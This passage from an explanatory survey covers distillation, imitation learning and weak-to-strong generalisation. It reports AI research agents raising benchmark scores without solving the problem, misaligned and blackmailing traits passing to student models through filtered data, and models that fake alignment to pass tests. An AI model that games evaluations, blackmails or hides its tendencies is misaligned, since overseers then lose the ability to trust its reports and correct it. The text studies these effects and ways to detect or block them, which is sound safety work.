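4. For the group it set aside, it divides the average squared push along each direction by λⱼ, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and adds up the results.
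5. It does the same for each of the ten groups and averages the ten totals.

Lower scores are better. A squared push of 1 adds 1/0.5 = 2 to the total along a direction with a 50% share, but 1/0.05 = 20 along a direction with a 5% share. A teacher therefore scores well if its answers require only small changes to the student and one batch of answers pushes the student in much the same directions as the rest.

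GRACE's rank correlation with the student's accuracy was 0.86, and the teacher it selected produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. It was less accurate with a 3-billion-parameter student on harder problems, where the teacher it selected produced a student 3.9 points below the best. Choosing the most accurate teacher instead produced a student 5.9 points below the best. A teacher could also get a misleadingly good score by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients. All the main tests used mathematics and small student models.

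The gradients also suggest why some accurate teachers do badly. Google's Gemma 2 models solved the problems well but wrote extremely short solutions, and learning from them required large changes to the student. Like a human teacher, a model that skips steps may be hard to learn from.

### Teachers that are too strong

Similar results appear in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and gave it 24 different teachers in turn. The student minimised

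L = (1 − α) × (loss on the real next token) + α × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

where α sets how much the student relies on the teacher. The table shows the average change in accuracy on 15 tests, as a percentage of the accuracy of a student trained without a teacher:

| Teacher's training | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion tokens | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
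| 100 billion tokens | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion tokens | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The teacher in the top left was smaller and less trained than the student, yet it helped a little. The strongest teacher, at the bottom right, helped less than one the same size as the student. The weakest teachers, trained on only 10 billion tokens, mostly did harm.

A weak teacher can help because the student still learns mainly from real text, and the teacher's probabilities add information about other words that would have fitted. With weak teachers, the best weight on those probabilities, α, was usually 0.2. The best α rose as the teachers improved, but for the 3.8-billion-parameter teacher it fell from 0.8 when the teacher had trained on 80 billion tokens to 0.5 when it had trained on 300 billion.

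These effects are small. The student without a teacher averaged about 40%, so even a 4.3% improvement is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also tried six values of α for each teacher and reported the best one for each type of test, which slightly overstates the benefit of distillation. Weak teachers helped larger students even less. An 8-billion-parameter student gained 0.6% from a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher and lost 0.3% with the smallest teacher.

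Developers of commercial models have run into the same limit. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Mistral AI made three small models from one with 24 billion parameters. Mistral removed the least important parts to leave 14 billion parameters, trained the result to match the original model's probabilities, and then repeated the process to reach 8 billion and 3 billion. The original model was a better teacher in pretraining than Mistral Medium 3, a much stronger model, but Mistral Medium 3 was the better teacher in the later fine-tuning stage.

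The Ministral team does not explain why the two stages differ. Perhaps a student in pretraining must imitate its teacher on every kind of text, which uses up its limited capacity, while fine-tuning covers a narrower range of tasks. The team also found that training on the teacher's probabilities alone worked better than any mixture with the real next token, whereas Lu and Liu generally found mixtures better. The two results may be compatible, since Lu and Liu's students relied more on better teachers, and the Ministral students began as cut-down copies of their teacher.

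This limit is usually called the *capacity gap*. A small student may be unable to represent a large teacher's policy, and the best guarantees for behaviour cloning fail in that case. Long reasoning makes the problem worse. When the Ministral team fine-tuned its 3-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions, the model became wordy and repetitive, and some of its answers never ended. Training it to match a teacher's probabilities, instead of only the text, reduced the problem. Panigrahi and colleagues chose teachers that reason briefly, partly because earlier work had found that long reasoning does not necessarily help students this small.

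### Style without accuracy

In early 2023, many developers tried to reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that these models picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and followed instructions better than before, but improved little at factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. The models had looked impressive at first, and crowd workers who compared their answers with ChatGPT's had trouble seeing the difference, probably because a fluent, confident answer looks right to someone who doesn't check it.

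Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open models needed better base models, since imitation could not close such a large gap in ability. Later distillation, with far more data and access to the teacher's probabilities, did transfer problem solving. The smallest Ministral base model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 60.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen 3's 4-billion-parameter base model scored 40.5%, although the Qwen 3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens and the Ministral models on 1 to 3 trillion. The Ministral count excludes the parent model's training, part of which the small models inherited.

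All three Ministral models also beat their parent's base version on those problems:

| Test | Parent, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 55.8% | 67.6% | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| Trivia questions | 79.3% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 59.2% |

The mathematics result may come partly from the choice of teacher, because a fine-tuned version of the parent taught mathematics better than the base version did. The trivia scores fell steadily as the students got smaller, so the 2023 finding still partly holds. A small student can learn methods from a large teacher more easily than it can store the teacher's facts.

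### Averaging out mistakes

A student can also surpass its teachers if it learns from several who make different mistakes. Suppose three teachers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If 11 teachers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If three teachers with the same accuracy always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. And if three independent teachers are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

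Behaviour cloning can produce this kind of vote without anyone designing it. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues named the effect *transcendence* and demonstrated it in chess. They trained a model to predict the moves in games between beginners, all rated 1000 or lower. When the model nearly always played the move to which it gave the highest probability, its rating reached about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent usually scores about 95% of the available game points.

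The method lowers the sampling temperature T, which replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose 40% of beginners find the best move in some position, and the rest are spread evenly over five blunders, at 12% each. A clone that samples at T = 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, as the beginners do. At T = 0.5 the rate rises to 69%, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

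But if 45% of the beginners fall into the same trap, the low-temperature clone falls into it every time. The study found that models trained on players rated up to 1000 or 1300 surpassed their teachers, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not. The stronger players' moves were less varied, so there were fewer scattered mistakes to average out.

### Learning which direction is better

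Voting requires some teachers to be right in each situation. A learner can go further if it knows which demonstrations are better than others, even if none of them is good. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced a method called T-REX that does this:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A network learns a reward for each state, so that better demonstrations get higher totals. If two demonstrations have predicted totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network gives the second a probability of exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)) of being the better one, and training makes the true ranking as probable as possible.
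3. The learner practises by reinforcement learning with the predicted reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot sees three deliveries that take 10, 8 and 6 minutes, ranked from worst to best. A method that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour would aim for 8 minutes. T-REX can learn from the ranking a reward that falls with each extra minute, so a 4-minute route that nobody demonstrated would earn more than any of the three. In tests on Atari games and simulated robots, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

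Like other inferred rewards, this one can depend on a misleading feature. If the fastest driver also happened to drive closest to the shelves, the reward may favor being close to them, and with practice the robot may drive closer than any driver did.

D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced later the same year, removes the need for a person to do the ranking. It clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone several times with increasing amounts of random action mixed in. A clone that acts at random half the time will usually do worse than one that does so a tenth of the time, so D-REX ranks the runs by their amount of noise. The rest works as in T-REX. The method requires a clone that is clearly better than random, since otherwise adding noise makes no difference to its performance.

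### Exploring beyond the demonstrations

Rewarding novelty can help a learner outperform its demonstrator without any ranking. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a learner three rewards at once, without showing it the game's score. The first was for resembling the demonstrator, as in generative adversarial imitation learning. The second was for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicted badly, and the third was for visiting states unlike those it had recently visited.

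In six Atari games, the demonstrations covered only a tenth of the play before the demonstrator first lost a life. The learner outscored the demonstrator in all six. On average it scored 5.33 times as much as the demonstrator, with a range of 1.1 to 11.3 times.

Little of this came from imitation. Without the reward for resembling the demonstrator, the learner still averaged 4.71 times the demonstrator's score. With that reward alone, it averaged 0.37 times. In most of the games, players earn points by reaching new places and staying alive, so a curious player scores well. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this match between novelty and the task. Where the two don't match, as in warehouse delivery, a robot with the same rewards might explore every aisle without delivering anything.

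### Repairing and criticising flawed demonstrations

Demonstrations are often mostly good, with a few bad steps. Developers can estimate each demonstrator's skill and give less weight to the weaker ones, but this discards any useful information in the bad steps. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Yong and Sun, 2025) describes a system that repairs those steps instead. The system flags states and actions that look unusual and trains on the rest to reconstruct an action from its state, or a state from its action. It then replaces the flagged values with reconstructions. This suits random faults such as sensor noise, but, like ILEED, the system would not detect a mistake that most of the demonstrators share.

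An agent can also learn from bad demonstrations when they come with written criticism. In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a program attaches to every recorded step a short text on how far the task has progressed, whether the action was good, and how the movement should change. A small language model learns from both good and bad demonstrations to predict these texts from the state and action. The robot's policy then trains on the expert's demonstrations, with an extra penalty when its own action would make the text about the expert's action less likely.

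In a task where a robot arm pushes two blocks into two target zones, ordinary cloning succeeded 34.4% of the time and cloning with critiques 47.2%. Reducing each critique to a single number gave 38.8%, and reducing it to a set of categories gave 40.4%, so the wording of the critiques seems to have helped. Critiques helped less in several other tasks. With a more capable diffusion policy, they raised success in the block task only from 83.6% to 88.0%.

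The critiques have to be accurate. The researchers wrote templates for each task, which produced critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the critiques for a task of putting a lid on a box, its advice about movement agreed with the templates only 18.8% of the time. The success rate then fell from 80.4% to 55.2%, about the same as cloning without critiques. The bad demonstrations also help the learner see what makes the expert's actions good, but nothing in the training rewards it for doing better than the expert.

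### Weak teachers and strong students

If AI systems become more capable than people, their human teachers will be the weaker party. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI tested a version of this problem with a small model in the human's place. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the following design:

1. Train a small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task.
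2. Have it label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

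When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 0.5, meaning that GPT-4 made up about half the gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The student can surpass its teacher because it already has much of the relevant ability from pretraining. The teacher's labels show it which task to do, and many of the teacher's mistakes are so irregular that they are hard to learn. With enough training, though, a large model can learn the mistakes too.

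To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differ from the teacher's. This raised the PGR on language tasks to nearly 0.8. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) describes the resulting performance as close to GPT-3.5's. But the simple method worked badly for training ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and none of the improvements worked in every setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried a range of methods and found that only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

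The comparison with human teachers is also imperfect. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so a strong student may find people's mistakes much easier to predict than a small model's, and would then be more likely to copy them. Today's students have also already been trained on what people know about these tasks, which might not be true of a task that no human can do.

In 2026, AI agents greatly improved on the results of human researchers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, two researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods for predicting which chat answer people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a PGR of 0.97 after working on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost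 of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.78, shows where such gains can come from. It treats the teacher's label as evidence and combines it with the student's own opinion by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student, before any fine-tuning, gives answer A a 70% chance of being the better one. The teacher prefers B, and on examples like this it is right 60% of the time. The probability that A is better is then

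(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 61%

so the student trains on a label that leans towards A, against its teacher. After training, the method uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeats the process. Another method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the examples where the teacher's labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar answers.

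The figure of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works in general. The agents could check their scores on the test set as often as they liked, so they could choose whatever happened to suit it. Some also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Applying the best method to new tasks was a fairer test. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second method tested this way recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse in programming, where its own first guesses were much poorer.

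Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with Anthropic's own training data. The improvement was only half a point, which could have been chance. They attribute this to the model's initial preferences between answers being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

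## What else does a student model inherit from its teacher?

Developers distil models to pass on skill, but a student can also pick up its teacher's preferences, habits and faults. In experiments since 2025, deleting every training example that showed an unwanted behaviour often failed to stop the student from learning it, sometimes even when the training data had no visible connection with the behaviour.

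### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave this name to the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Their main experiment worked like this:

1. They told a language model in its *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, that it loved owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher continued lists of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384".
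3. A program discarded every answer that did not match a strict format of numbers and punctuation.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favourite animal?"

*LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's summary of the study published in *Nature*, reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time.

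The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or worked solutions to mathematics problems instead of number lists. Students inherited harmful behavior as well as harmless preferences. Cloud and colleagues used a *misaligned* teacher, which gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, but students trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers. So did students trained on the teacher's mathematics solutions, even though the filter kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless.

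The evidence suggests that the filters had not simply missed some hints. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and found none. They also asked language models to identify the trait from the data, which did not work reliably. The best evidence is that number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. If the lists contained a readable clue about owls, they should have affected the Qwen2.5 student too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version.

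### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. If a student starts with the same weights its teacher once had, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, and generally moves it closer.

The simplest case needs only a little algebra. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and Δ the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

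δ = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

which is a square and so can't be negative. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) spells out the consequence. The squared distance between the two sets of weights changes by ‖δ‖² − 2δ · Δ, so a small enough step brings the student closer whenever the overlap is positive.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its liking for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is 2a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises both weights by 0.1, so its number rises from 0 to 0.3. The student, whose weights are still 0, takes one step towards writing 0.3, with a learning rate of η = 0.1. This raises a by 0.06 and b by 0.03, so its liking for owls rises by 0.09, although nobody trained it on owls.

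A different model might compute its number as a − 2b. One step towards the same 0.3 raises a by 0.03 and lowers b by 0.06, so its liking for owls falls by 0.03. The number 0.3 has no connection to owls, and training on it passes on the preference only to a model whose weights link the two outputs as the teacher's do.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues' student had learned about 3s from its teacher's probabilities on other digits, but the new student saw neither handwritten digits nor the teacher's digit probabilities. It learned only to match some of the teacher's extra outputs, which had no assigned meaning, and could then classify digits.

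The theorem covers a single training step from the shared starting point, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from the digit task that the overlap can persist through training and contributes to the transfer. For language models, researchers have had to use experiments to find out how closely related the teacher and student need to be.

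### How closely related must the models be?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with families of small models that differ in known ways. They trained students on number lists and compared each student with control students trained on lists from an unbiased model. The table shows results for students of Pythia and OLMo teachers. A run counts as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did.

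| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect can therefore occur without a shared origin, contrary to what the earlier results suggested, but it is much weaker. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that its general command of language suffered.

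Larger models show a similar gap. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from misaligned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Qwen students of the Qwen teacher gave harmful answers 45% of the time. When the student and teacher were different models, the rate was below 1% in all six pairings.

On-policy distillation behaves differently, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from text. Tang and colleagues had students write ordinary passages, removed any that mentioned bears or used related words, and trained the students to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that preferred bears. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

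Much of this transfer happens because a teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even where the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the probabilities, transfer fell sharply between copies of the same model and almost vanished when a Pythia model taught a larger one. Filtering only the text in on-policy distillation therefore leaves part of the teacher's preference in the probabilities the student learns from.

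The location of the signal in number lists seems to vary between models. Schrodi and colleagues traced it to a few *divergence tokens*, places where teachers with different traits would write different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that hiding these tokens during training removes most of the transfer. But Tang and colleagues found that in small Pythia models, much of the signal lay in how often the teacher used each number. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained. In OLMo models, only 5% to 36% remained. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

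### A direction in the student's internal activity

In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues proposed in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a student acquires the trait by learning a *steering vector*. While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to make the model behave in a certain way, such as talking more about cats.

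A system prompt such as "You love cats" also shifts the activations. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift in the teacher and called it the teacher's vector. The shift makes the teacher praise cats, as expected, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. A filter removes the praise but leaves the numbers. To predict those numbers well, the student learns a similar shift, which also makes it favor cats.

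They tested the account at both ends of the process:

- As the student trained, the average shift in its activations became more and more closely aligned with the teacher's vector. In students of an unbiased teacher, the alignment stayed near 0.1 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.
- Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favour the animal without any fine-tuning. Cancelling the shift in the trained student removed more than half of its preference.
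- When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote its lists, almost nothing passed to the student, even though the system prompt was still there. When they added the vector and left out the prompt, the preference did pass on.

The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the animal's vector shifted the original model's answers more, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model's answers, and students did not acquire those preferences. The account can also explain why transfer depends on a model's origin, since different models represent the same idea with different directions. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers that a similarly biased Qwen had written.

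Some of the effect remains unexplained. The student's vector did not fully account for its preference, and Gemma acquired preferences much more weakly than Qwen for no known reason. Blank and colleagues also found transfer only when they used both an adaptive training method and LoRA. The adaptive method scales the step for each weight separately, and they could not explain why it mattered. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to them.

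Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that subliminal learning depends on LoRA. In their tests, the effect was strongest with a LoRA add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, obtained the effect with add-ons of every size and when training all the weights, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Tang and colleagues also obtained it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model with a non-adaptive method.

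Nief and colleagues trained students with Qwen's standard system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. A developer whose safety tests use different instructions from those used in training could easily miss a trait that the student has acquired.

### Ways to block or detect the transfer

One remedy is to keep the student close to its original behaviour early in training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) call this *liminal training*. They penalise the student for moving away from the original model's probabilities, much as Kaplan and colleagues did to protect old facts. The penalty is at full strength for the first pass through the data and then fades to zero.

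They tested it on five models. The teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the averages were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
|---|---|---|
| Change in probability of naming the teacher's animal, percentage points | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Improvement in mathematics, percentage points | +23.0 | +22.2 |

Liminal training worked better than rewording the prompts or freezing some of the model's layers. The loss in performance varied between models, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points of its improvement in mathematics. A penalty late in training worked less well than an early one, probably because the student had already picked up the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues could not get misalignment to transfer in their models, so they could not test whether the method prevents that transfer.

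Liu and colleagues tested a method that uses a fixed set of test answers to measure how far the student has drifted towards a chosen trait, and adds a penalty only when the drift leaves a narrow range around zero. With a misaligned Qwen teacher, it lowered the rate of harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45% with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. Liminal training, which penalises every kind of change, lowered accuracy by about 12 points for the same level of safety. However, Liu's method requires the developer to know which trait to measure.

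Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, try to find the trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, then fine-tune a copy of the same model on each. Useful skills should change the weights by different amounts for each task, while the teacher's trait should change them in much the same way every time. They therefore look for the most consistent change by dividing the average change along each direction by its variance.

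Suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 5 and 8 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 compared with 1, but its variance is 6, while the trait's is about 0.0067. Dividing each average by its variance gives the trait a score of about 150 and the skill a score below 1. The developer can then exaggerate the high-scoring change, see how the model behaves, and remove the change if it is unwanted.

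This worked for animal preferences in a Qwen model, with little effect on task performance. But the method always produces some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone has to interpret the result. It also fails if the trait is useful for the tasks, because the trait and the skills then vary together.

Researchers can sometimes identify the trait from the data before training a student. If a teacher wrote its answers under a hidden system prompt, no other prompt should make those answers more probable on average. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this fact to search for the hidden prompt. They first put a block of adjustable numbers in the prompt's place and train these numbers to predict the data. They then ask the model to describe the block in words, and build a prompt from the sentences that predict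 the data best.

The search identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 7 for the best existing method. From one teacher's number lists, it recovered a prompt about "a profound love for cats". It could also identify the trait in datasets whose students had not acquired it. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained those students, some did acquire the trait, so its absence in a student is weak evidence that the data are clean. The search was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt.

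### Traits that survive deletion

Most of these experiments used artificial traits and meaningless data. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied a more practical case in 2026, when they asked why developers find it so hard to filter unwanted behaviour out of the data for supervised fine-tuning. They call the behaviours *hereditary traits*, and they examined three in Gemini 3 Flash:

- **Negative emotion**: the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.
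- **Date confusion**: the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents dated 2026.
- **Blackmail**: the model blackmails someone in a contrived test that gives it the opportunity.

The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, paired them with answers from different teachers, and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. The student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers showed date confusion and blackmail, but the one trained on the original Olmo answers, written by two other companies' models, largely did not. The prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the answers. Negative emotion fell with all the teachers, which suggests that it depended more on Gemini's usual prompts than on the teacher.

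Next, they mixed the two sets of answers. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The pattern was the same for both:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Student's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo data's answers | Trait present |
| Olmo data's answers | Gemini's answers | Trait absent |
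| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Trait present |

Using a different teacher's answers for 5% to 10% of the prompts removed the behaviour, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After the deletion, the student has no examples of how to handle dates or role-play, so it seems to behave in a way that fits the rest of Gemini's answers. The replacement answers give it examples of a different behaviour to learn.

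The Google DeepMind team does not think this is subliminal learning. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro began with different weights, and subliminal learning had seemed to require shared starting weights. The students also showed less date confusion and more blackmail than the teacher, so they did not simply copy it. Tang and colleagues found that some transfer can occur without shared starting weights, which weakens the first argument. But when the data were number lists, the transfer they found between different models was mostly small, so such transfer is unlikely to explain this strong an effect.

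The team offers two other explanations. The remaining answers may contain mild forms of the behaviour that a filter misses, or the student may infer what sort of assistant would have written the answers and behave like it. Blackmail seems to follow from a general readiness to play a role, which would explain why role-play prompts mattered, even though few people would have thought to filter them. The experiments do not settle which explanation is right. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, was enough to raise the rate of blackmail.

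An independent researcher repeated the study with open models and 20,000 prompts, using teachers and students from different families. The results for blackmail were similar. A Gemma teacher that blackmailed almost every time raised the rate in a Nemotron student from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing the answers to those prompts with another model's lowered it to 9%. But a Qwen student of the same teacher did not pick up the blackmail, so the effect also depends on the student.

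This time, negative emotion did depend on the teacher. It passed from a Gemma model to a Qwen student even after a filter had removed every answer with a detectable trace of it. A stricter filter that discarded about twice as many answers lowered the average negative-emotion score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

The replication also tested a new trait, denial of politically sensitive facts about China. Before training, a Llama student denied about 1% of these facts. After training on a Qwen teacher's answers, it denied about 35%, although the filter had found only four answers about sensitive Chinese topics to remove. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to about 5%.

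### What filtering can and cannot do

Filtering is still useful because it removes explicit examples that would teach the behaviour directly. When the 660 questions about China came with the Qwen teacher's own answers, the student denied 48% of the facts instead of 35%. But a filter checks each example separately for content it can recognise, so it misses statistical patterns that affect only related models, probabilities that never appear as text, and a character that shows only across thousands of ordinary answers.

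Replacing answers works better than deleting them, but the developer has to know what the unwanted trait is and which prompts influence it. In the blackmail experiments, someone had to guess that role-play mattered. A different teacher is also likely to pass on its own traits.

This makes it important to know which model wrote each part of a dataset. A list of numbers that looks harmless may still make a student misaligned if a misaligned model built on the same base model wrote it. Developers who record the source can test the teacher for unwanted behaviour before using its answers, and test the student for the same behaviour afterwards. Choosing a teacher with a different base model reduces the risk from patterns like those in the number lists, but the hereditary traits still passed between model families.

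Cloud and colleagues point out that testing the teacher may not be enough either, because a model that only pretends to be aligned may behave well in every test and still pass on its real tendencies through its data. They therefore recommend safety checks that examine more than a model's behaviour. Nature Asia's summary gives the example of monitoring the model's internal mechanisms.

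## How does bad guidance spread among agents that learn from each other?

When agents learn from each other, one agent's mistake can become guidance for many others, even if each agent reasons perfectly.

### Information cascades

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied agents that face the same choice one after another. Each agent has some private evidence and sees what the earlier agents chose, but not their evidence. An *information cascade* starts when the earlier choices outweigh any private evidence the next agent could have, so that agent follows them regardless of its own evidence.

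Suppose warehouse robots arrive one at a time at a junction where one of two aisles is blocked. Each robot's sensor picks out the open aisle correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a robot follows its own sensor.

1. The first robot follows its sensor.
2. The second robot also ends up following its sensor. If its reading disagrees with the first robot's choice, the evidence is one against one.
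3. If the first two went the same way, the third has two readings for that aisle and at most one against, so it follows them. Its choice then reveals nothing about its own sensor, and every later robot is in the same position.
4. If the first two went different ways, their readings cancel out and the third robot starts afresh.

Both robots in a pair are right with probability 0.49 and wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they split, and the next pair decides. The probability that the group settles on the blocked aisle is therefore

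0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

A larger group does not help, because a cascade has started by the tenth robot about 99% of the time. A queue of a thousand robots is right about as often as a majority vote of five robots that cannot see each other's choices. If the thousand robots shared their sensor readings instead of only their choices, they would almost certainly find the open aisle.

In the original model, agents toss a coin when the evidence is even, and about 25% of groups settle on the wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, point out that a slightly overconfident agent, which trusts its own evidence in a tie, helps later agents because they cannot tell a coin toss from real evidence. A slightly better-informed leader can do harm. If the first robot's sensor is right 71% of the time, the second robot and all later ones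 defer to it, so the group is right 71% of the time instead of 84%.

Cascades need not form if agents can finely adjust their actions to match their evidence, or if a few agents have extremely strong evidence, but learning may still be slow.

### Rogers' paradox

Copying can also spread outdated guidance. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes a hypothetical species in which some individuals give up some fitness to find out what works now, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

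With invented numbers, suppose the right route earns a robot 10 points a day and finding it costs 2. The layout changes on 10% of days, after which an old route is worth nothing on average. If a share p of the robots are copiers, and copying is free, Rogers' formula gives a copier an average of

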